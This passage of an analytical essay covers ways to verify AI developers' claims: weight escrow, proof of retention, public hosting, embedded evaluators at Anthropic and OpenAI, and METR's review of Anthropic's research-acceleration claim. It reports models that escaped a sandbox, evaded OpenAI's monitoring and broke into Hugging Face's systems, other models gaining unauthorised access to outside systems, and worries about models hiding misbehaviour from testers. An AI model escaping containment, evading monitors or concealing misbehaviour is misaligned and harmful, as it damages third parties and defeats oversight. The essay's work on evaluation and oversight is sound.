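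Anthropic's promise doesn't involve an outside custodian or give scientists a right to use the models. It could also end if the company does, which is when escrow would be most useful. It might not cover the unreleased version of Claude that Alpöge used for the Riemann proof, depending on whether Anthropic counts that as significant internal use.

Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept open to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant these requests liberally. It kept Opus 3 available partly because users were fond of it, and did not commit to doing the same for every later model.

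*Proof of retention* proposes a way to check promises like Anthropic's without a second copy. The lab would regularly publish a short proof that it still holds a file matching a registered fingerprint. In a simple version, an auditor with one-time access to the file picks 100 secret random numbers, puts each one in front of the file, hashes the two together and keeps the hash. Every year the auditor reveals one number and asks the lab for the matching hash. A lab that had deleted the file could not compute it, and the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights.

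The post estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model for thirty years costs around $10,000. It also calls the method strictly safer than escrow because nobody makes a new copy. That is right about theft, but a lab can prove every year that it has the file and still refuse to let anyone run it. For most retired models, such a proof plus access on request seems better than a deposit. Escrow is worth its extra risk mainly where the developer may refuse access or go out of business, and where no regulator has the legal power to inspect the weights.

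### Hosting on public computers

Another option is for a public research computer to hold the models and run them for scientists. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) suggest investigating outside access to models through secure and trusted computing clusters, including public ones. They also want retired models to stay available so that researchers can repeat published work. At the time, they found preliminary work on secure testing but no established practice.

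A public host would have less reason than a developer to turn away an unfriendly scientist. But public research has far less computing power than companies do, and a frontier model would have to share it with climate simulations and other work. Software is a problem too. Reuel and colleagues cite evidence that common machine-learning frameworks can lose more than 40% of their key functions when moved to hardware they weren't built for. Google runs Gemini on chips it designed, so a public host might have to buy the same chips or accept slightly different results. This problem grows as a model ages and its original hardware wears out.

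Public hosting therefore seems most realistic for models a few years old, which need less computing power than new ones and are worth less to a thief. That would help historians of AI and people repeating old studies, but not anyone checking a claim about a newly released model.

### The Census Bureau's research rooms

The US Census Bureau lets outside researchers study confidential records on people and businesses that it can't hand over. The researchers analyse the records in secure rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, many of which are at universities.

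Applicants need an approved project, a background investigation and fingerprinting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. Foreign nationals must have lived in the United States for three of the last five years, according to the Wisconsin RDC, one of the centers. Successful applicants receive "Special Sworn Status", which binds them to secrecy for life and exposes them to the same penalties as the Bureau's own employees. The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists these as up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

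The Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* explains that the data files stay on servers in Bowie, Maryland, not in the rooms themselves. Researchers use "thin clients", machines that can only display what the server sends and pass back mouse and keyboard input. Researchers can't use the internet, bring in a laptop, or open the door for a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Cameras monitor the room, and staff log what every user does.

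Researchers can take results out of a supervised facility only after a review. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures DAP Handbook 2024* (2024) requires this review for any output, including notes and programs, because a table about a small enough group can reveal one person's answers. Until the review is over, researchers can't discuss the results outside the room, even with approved members of their own team.

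The physical room may matter less than it seems. The Census Bureau now makes most of its own confidential data eligible for remote access by sworn researchers with approved projects. Central servers, legal penalties and the review of results remain as controls.

A supervised research facility for AI would suit exploratory work better than an enclave whose code both sides must approve in advance, because reviewers would check only what left the building. Scientists would have less privacy, however, since whoever runs the facility could see everything they tried.

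### Where the comparison fails

Census researchers mostly study the economy and the population, and they don't usually check whether the Census Bureau's own claims are true. The Bureau can choose its researchers freely, and under its handbook nobody has a right to be appointed. An AI developer with the same freedom could turn away its harshest critics or use the review of results to delay bad news. A company's own offices can serve as a supervised site, but an independent custodian would be better placed to choose the visitors and review the results.

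The secrets also differ. A frontier model's weights are too large to copy out by hand, but one page of handwritten notes could contain a helpful-only model's instructions for making a weapon, so reviewers would need to know biology and computer security as well as statistics.

Unlike a dataset, a model can write and run code. Cutting off the internet makes the facility safer but rules out some realistic tests of AI agents. Allowing a connection carries the risk that AISI encountered when agents in its cyber tests acted against real people.

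The legal threat would probably be weaker too. Prosecutors can use trade secret law against someone who steals an AI company's technology, as they did with a former Google employee. But a visiting scientist who was merely careless would mostly face a contract dispute, and wouldn't be bound by anything like the oath that census researchers take.

### A second target for thieves

Every extra copy gives thieves another place to try. If a developer had a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and a less experienced custodian had a 5% chance, the chance of losing at least one copy would be:

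1 − 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 6.9%

These figures are invented and assume that the two risks are independent, but they show how a weak custodian can account for most of the total risk. A custodian holding weights from several companies would be an even more attractive target. Deposited weights become less valuable to a thief as better models appear.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates access to read a model's internals, including its weights, as a high risk for theft. It rates ordinary queries as a medium risk, because someone can train an imitation of the model on the answers. Google supported the project and has an interest in keeping its weights private, but the ratings drew on 39 experts, including outside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative.

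Their clearest example is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is strong evidence against sending copies to many researchers, but weaker evidence against relying on a single custodian who never releases a copy.

Such a custodian would need most of the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside access: screened staff, hardware security keys, logged sessions, accounts that expire automatically, and machines that don't allow exports. It could also keep the stored file encrypted without holding the whole key, so that a thief couldn't use the file. But if the developer held the only key, it could veto every test.

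Splitting the key avoids both problems. If the key is 7, the developer picks a random slope, such as 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The developer keeps the point (1, 10), gives (2, 13) to the custodian and gives (3, 16) to a court or university. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the y-axis, but a single point is consistent with any key. The custodian and the court or university could therefore open the deposit together, but not separately, over the developer's objection. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

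The weights still have to be decrypted before the model can run, and that is when a thief or a corrupt employee has the best chance to steal them. An enclave with attestation would reduce the danger. Without one, the custodian needs security close to the developer's own, which few universities or escrow companies are likely to have.

Running the model would also cost far more than storing it. A model with 400 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 400 GB and needs at least five H100s with 80 GB of memory each, or in practice a server with eight. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that server costs about $4,000 for a week of testing or $210,000 for a year. Frontier models may be several times larger, and developers don't usually publish their size. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number. A custodian could avoid most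 of this expense by renting the machines only for tests, but it would still have to pay for guards, security engineers and expert reviewers all year.

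## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. They can look into how staff use a model and what they knew when they decided to release it. Weights preserved in escrow don't show either. The idea was mostly a proposal until 2026. By December of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to host evaluators, on rather different terms.

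### What evaluators can see from inside

A remote evaluator works mostly with a model, some documents and answers to written questions, all supplied by the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators on site could also use the company's training environments and monitoring systems, read incident reports, interview engineers and sit in on meetings.

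Suppose a company says that its staff review every serious warning about the AI agents it uses internally. It could send a remote tester a description of the process and a few well-handled examples. An embedded evaluator could pick a week at random, list that week's warnings and ask the engineer on duty what happened to each one. The embedded evaluator would probably find out if half of them had sat unread because of a staffing gap, which the remote tester would almost certainly miss.

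Access to training records would also help with METR's worry that a future model might seem well behaved only because it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. An evaluator inside the company could compare checkpoints, find when the misbehaviour stopped appearing in the records, and ask what the company had changed around then.

Embedded evaluators would also make ordinary capability claims easier to check. An evaluator inside Anthropic could, with permission, read the transcripts behind the Riemann proof and see how much Alpöge steered Claude. An evaluator at any developer could find out whether a published score was the best of fifty runs.

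A company could try to rebuild its internal systems for remote testers, but the real systems change constantly as models get new tools and permissions, and Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate. Working on site can also be safer for the company, because it can supply the laptops and lock the room instead of issuing credentials that work over the internet.

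### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally exploited a flaw in their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. They evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue for much earlier access. The incident happened long before the final checkpoint that outside testers usually receive, so no test of that checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo also raises the familiar concerns about internal use and evaluation awareness, and points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

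Other incidents support the point about timing. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got onto the internet through misconfigured cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A similar case at Meta came to light in August. In all these cases the harm came from testing a model, so a release decision would have come too late to prevent it.

It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own staff missed the problem despite having employee-level access, and an outsider would have needed to examine the right sandbox at the right time. Still, outsiders who probed companies' internal monitoring in exercises did find previously unknown weaknesses, which suggests that they can notice problems that staff miss. The safest version of Apollo's claim is that embedded evaluators would have had a chance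 of catching the problem, unlike testers waiting for the final checkpoint.

Evaluators can also help after an incident. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had limitations. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

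An evaluator already working at OpenAI would have known the systems and had a contract. OpenAI would probably also have benefited, since it reported that the incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to pace the development of frontier models. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking this step without waiting for its competitors.

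OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the approach.

"Employee-like" access can mean many things, because few employees see everything. Someone in OpenAI's marketing department presumably can't open the logs of a training run. Charnock and colleagues offer a more useful standard, under which evaluators should have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They should also get anything else they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

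Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before findings are published. This makes sense for a security hole, since publishing it early would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's public claim is false, because nobody can exploit the finding and people may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

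Eight days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo called these principles a minimal starting point, but the pilot it agreed on with OpenAI six weeks later fell short of them.

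### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began hosting six METR staff in October. OpenAI announced its own pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

| Evaluator and host | Staff and duration | Systems | Further access and payment | Redaction and publication |
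|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; ongoing from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment team can use | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Apollo can ask OpenAI for talks with other staff | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
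| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves each person; six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models with unedited reasoning, some internal alignment tests, transcripts | OpenAI decides on further access; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | One public report, on released models only; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication |
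| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | – | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is the broadest. METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Its solution is to let evaluators see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

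Each of OpenAI's pilots addresses a narrower question. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can choose what to search for, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

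Apollo has the most ambitious assignment, which is to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring them could detect the reasoning behind it.

Goodfire's pilot is the least like an outside check, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the pilot looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI may learn a great deal from the work, but outsiders will find it harder to use as evidence for OpenAI's claims.

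### What evaluators may publish

The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing results related to models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that the model routinely deceived its testers, it would have to leave that finding out of its public report, which could cover only released models.

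That undercuts much of the reason for sending evaluators inside. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, and outsiders have the fewest other ways to check internal models. OpenAI does have legitimate reasons to keep unreleased models confidential, since evaluation results could reveal its progress and plans to competitors. Delaying publication until a model's release would protect most of those secrets and still let the public see the results eventually. Transluce's announcement leaves open whether a later release would lift the ban.

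The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions through OpenAI's executives to the committee, or go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. The committee could press OpenAI to fix a problem described in the report, but scientists outside OpenAI would still have no way to tell whether the problem existed.

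Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for two weeks, for example, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo couldn't access the records, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and that this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

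This rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a serious accusation. A formal attestation also puts the company on record, much like the checklist METR used for GPT-5. But OpenAI controls the attestations and also decides much of what Apollo can examine for itself. The rule works well only if Apollo has enough access to confirm an awkward statement without OpenAI's help.

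Redaction rights also vary. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so how much the public learns depends largely on how often OpenAI uses this right.

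Under its deal with METR, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*) but can require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). A reader could therefore end up with a conclusion but little of the evidence for it, as happened with METR's first report under the deal, in November. That report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

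Readers know this because METR negotiated the right to disclose it. METR can say whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. It will also document the conditions of its evaluation using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

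The evaluators' right to disclose refusals may be the most valuable term in these agreements. "We found no deception in the released models" is fairly reassuring by itself, but much less so if readers also learn that OpenAI refused access to half the relevant transcripts. Disclosure also gives the company a reason to grant access, because each refusal will look bad in the report. It can't help with records that an evaluator never thought to request, which is one reason conversations with staff matter so much.

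### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce said in its announcement that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is strong evidence that OpenAI's November pilots did not fulfill Altman's pledge, since Transluce had just signed the agreement and had no obvious reason to understate its access.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

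Some invented numbers show why the choice of employees matters. Suppose that 200 people work on a system and 10 of them know about a serious weakness. If an evaluator interviews 20 people at random, the chance of meeting at least one of those 10 is:

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 66%

If the company picks the 20 and happens to leave out all 10, the chance is zero. This can happen even if the company isn't hiding anything. It might choose senior managers who are good at explaining things, while the engineers who know about the weakness are two levels below them.

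OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it had chosen because they mattered most for important safety claims.

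These are decent reasons to start with a pilot. A company that has never hosted outsiders may reasonably want to find out what goes wrong before giving them its internal messages, which can include personnel matters, legal advice and technical secrets. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR much broader access a month earlier. A small pilot also falls short of employee-like access, even when there are good reasons to start small.

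Mowshowitz, whose view is probably the fairest, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily hosted credible partners, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI may still meet the pledge. It and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

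By early December, Apollo was publicly complaining about its pilot with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

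If Meinke's description is accurate, it is hard to see how Apollo could assess all four of its claims. Records from part of one training run could help show whether that part rewarded subversion. They would be of very little help in determining whether OpenAI's models had ever attempted subversion during internal use, since that claim covers other models and everything employees did with them.

OpenAI's description sounds broader. It said it would provide selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, staff support and computing resources. Timing could partly explain the difference, because OpenAI promised this access for the first stage of the work and Apollo plans a second. But OpenAI's list includes more than one model, so timing probably doesn't explain all of it. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but also in staying on good terms with OpenAI, which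 makes a public complaint in the middle of a pilot more credible.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

By mid-October, OpenAI had fired three researchers over accusations that they had shared confidential information with METR. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings exposed the dangers of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves.

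OpenAI's position can be defended on grounds of confidentiality. An employer can't let every researcher decide alone which secrets to pass to an outside organisation, even one it trusts with other information. METR also works inside Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so a leak to METR could hurt OpenAI's business even if nobody meant it to. And if employees routinely ignored the agreed channels, companies would have a good excuse to let fewer evaluators in.

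Evaluators depend on employees to tell them what they have overlooked. Koch's side has a strong argument that employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR may say nothing, even in approved interviews. OpenAI's rule that Apollo must report substantive approaches from other employees makes this worse, because someone with a concern about their own manager would have to raise it knowing the company would find out.

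Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared, how sensitive it was, and whether they had first tried to raise it inside the company. Dismissing someone for passing on a valuable training method would be very different from dismissing someone for warning METR that it had received misleading data. Either way, future evaluators would benefit from a written rule protecting employees who give them safety information in good faith, and from a secure channel for receiving it. The company could still discipline someone who used that channel to leak unrelated secrets.

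### Secrets, costs and evaluators' lack of authority

Embedded evaluators can learn secrets by accident as well as by request. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators might overhear conversations or pick up unwritten know-how from watching engineers work. Non-disclosure agreements help, but evaluators will still know what they learned after their contracts end.

Other industries have dealt with this for decades. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In the United States, some senior bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised for a year after leaving the regulator. An AI company could ask evaluators to wait a similar period before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues observe that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could pose less risk than the company's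 own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

Evaluators' notes also create legal risks for the company. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. An AI company that invites evaluators in could similarly create evidence against itself. A competitor that refuses them avoids this risk, so voluntary programmes put the more open companies at a disadvantage.

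Evaluators are also in short supply. Only a few organisations are qualified to do this work. METR has six people at Anthropic and is also carrying out assessments at OpenAI. An evaluator who spends months inside one company is unavailable to test another company's models. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because the systems change quickly. With the current number of evaluators, that would probably be possible at only a few companies.

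Gyges's objection is more basic: METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the law.

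The comparison with banking is overstated, but Gyges goes too far in concluding that the arrangement is close to worthless. METR can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, but it can discover that a claim is false and say so, which is what verification requires. Anthropic could respond by ending the arrangement. Doing so after such a public commitment would attract a lot of attention, but the risk of embarrassment protects METR much less than a legal right to stay would.

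Other scientists cannot easily repeat an embedded evaluator's work, even if the evaluator is perfectly independent. Anyone with enough computing power can recheck the Riemann proof, and anyone can watch ARC Prize's replays, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat what METR did there because the evidence is on Anthropic's computers. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. A second organisation could provide some repeatability by independently examining the same records. OpenAI has four organisations on site but has given them mostly different questions, so their reports will provide few chances to check one evaluator's findings against another's.

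## METR's check of Anthropic's claims about research speed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of a series about the dangers of its models. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR compared this claim with Anthropic's private records and published two reports on the subject on 5 November.

Few people paid much attention to the claim in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage led with Anthropic's rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which had risen from very low to low.

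### The factor-of-two threshold

The factor of two comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the current version took effect on 8 July, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic has to observe or expect its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration also has to be plausibly due to AI rather than to extra computing power or other inputs.

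The worry behind the threshold is that a model that speeds up AI research helps produce a better model sooner, which may then speed up research even more. Safety teams and outside testers would have less time with each new model. METR calls this an "early warning" threshold. A warning should come before the danger, so a company can cross the threshold while the risk from its models is still low.

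"Twice as fast" can mean several things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the August claim as a comparison with the speed of the work without AI. Cotra's summary of the policy compares today's progress with past progress. A third measure, how much faster each researcher works, can be far higher than either.

### The private version and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic gave METR a private, less confident version of the Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

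METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as about two than as below two.

METR was right about this. Suppose Anthropic's uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 1.97, with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, but even if the centre is lowered to 1.8, the chance is still about 25%. Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but readers could not have told from it that the company's estimate was so close to 2.

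METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the same week as the review, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

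### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second report, METR examined how fast Anthropic's research was going by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

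*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it had access to. The list also includes metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR never asked to try those models and worked from their scores instead. That choice seems reasonable, since METR wanted to know how quickly a whole series of models had improved, and a few weeks with one of them would not have shown that. But it meant that METR relied on Anthropic's scores for models that no outsider could test.

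Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR reported this, so readers at least know the check is missing.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

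### How fast the models were improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original. METR fitted separate trends to AECI scores from before and after October 2025 and compared their slopes.

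| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

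METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure would be less worrying for METR's conclusion.

Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. METR also knew when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place a model the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

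The choice of baseline may matter more than small differences in the estimate. The baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have gone through an unusually slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% above its average, an acceleration of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate, which is short of the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of METR's report, but the public numbers are not enough to tell whether it has.

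METR found speed gains on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, but was unsure how far those gains carry over to messier work. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarized the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

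### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

That guess makes the two meanings of "twice as fast" come apart. Suppose progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then run at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it:

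2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be

Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even while its models were improving at twice their old rate. This is a crude calculation because it adds the effects of the causes together, but outside evaluators must still first establish which comparison the company meant.

The 80% is also the least certain number in the assessment, because Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

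Employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra tries to show that 12 is not as absurd as it sounds. A model's capabilities depend on how much compute goes into training it and on better methods that get more out of each chip. Say that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four, with compute growing as before, takes three units from better methods. Finding those methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiment compute does not grow any faster:

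speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the speed then takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence because it depends on the assumption that labour counts for half of the work of finding methods. The same tripling would take only about 5 times as much labour if labour counted for two thirds of that work, and 27 times as much if it counted for one third. The argument shows that a large personal speed-up is compatible with a much smaller effect on the models, but it can't confirm either number.

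### The redacted evidence

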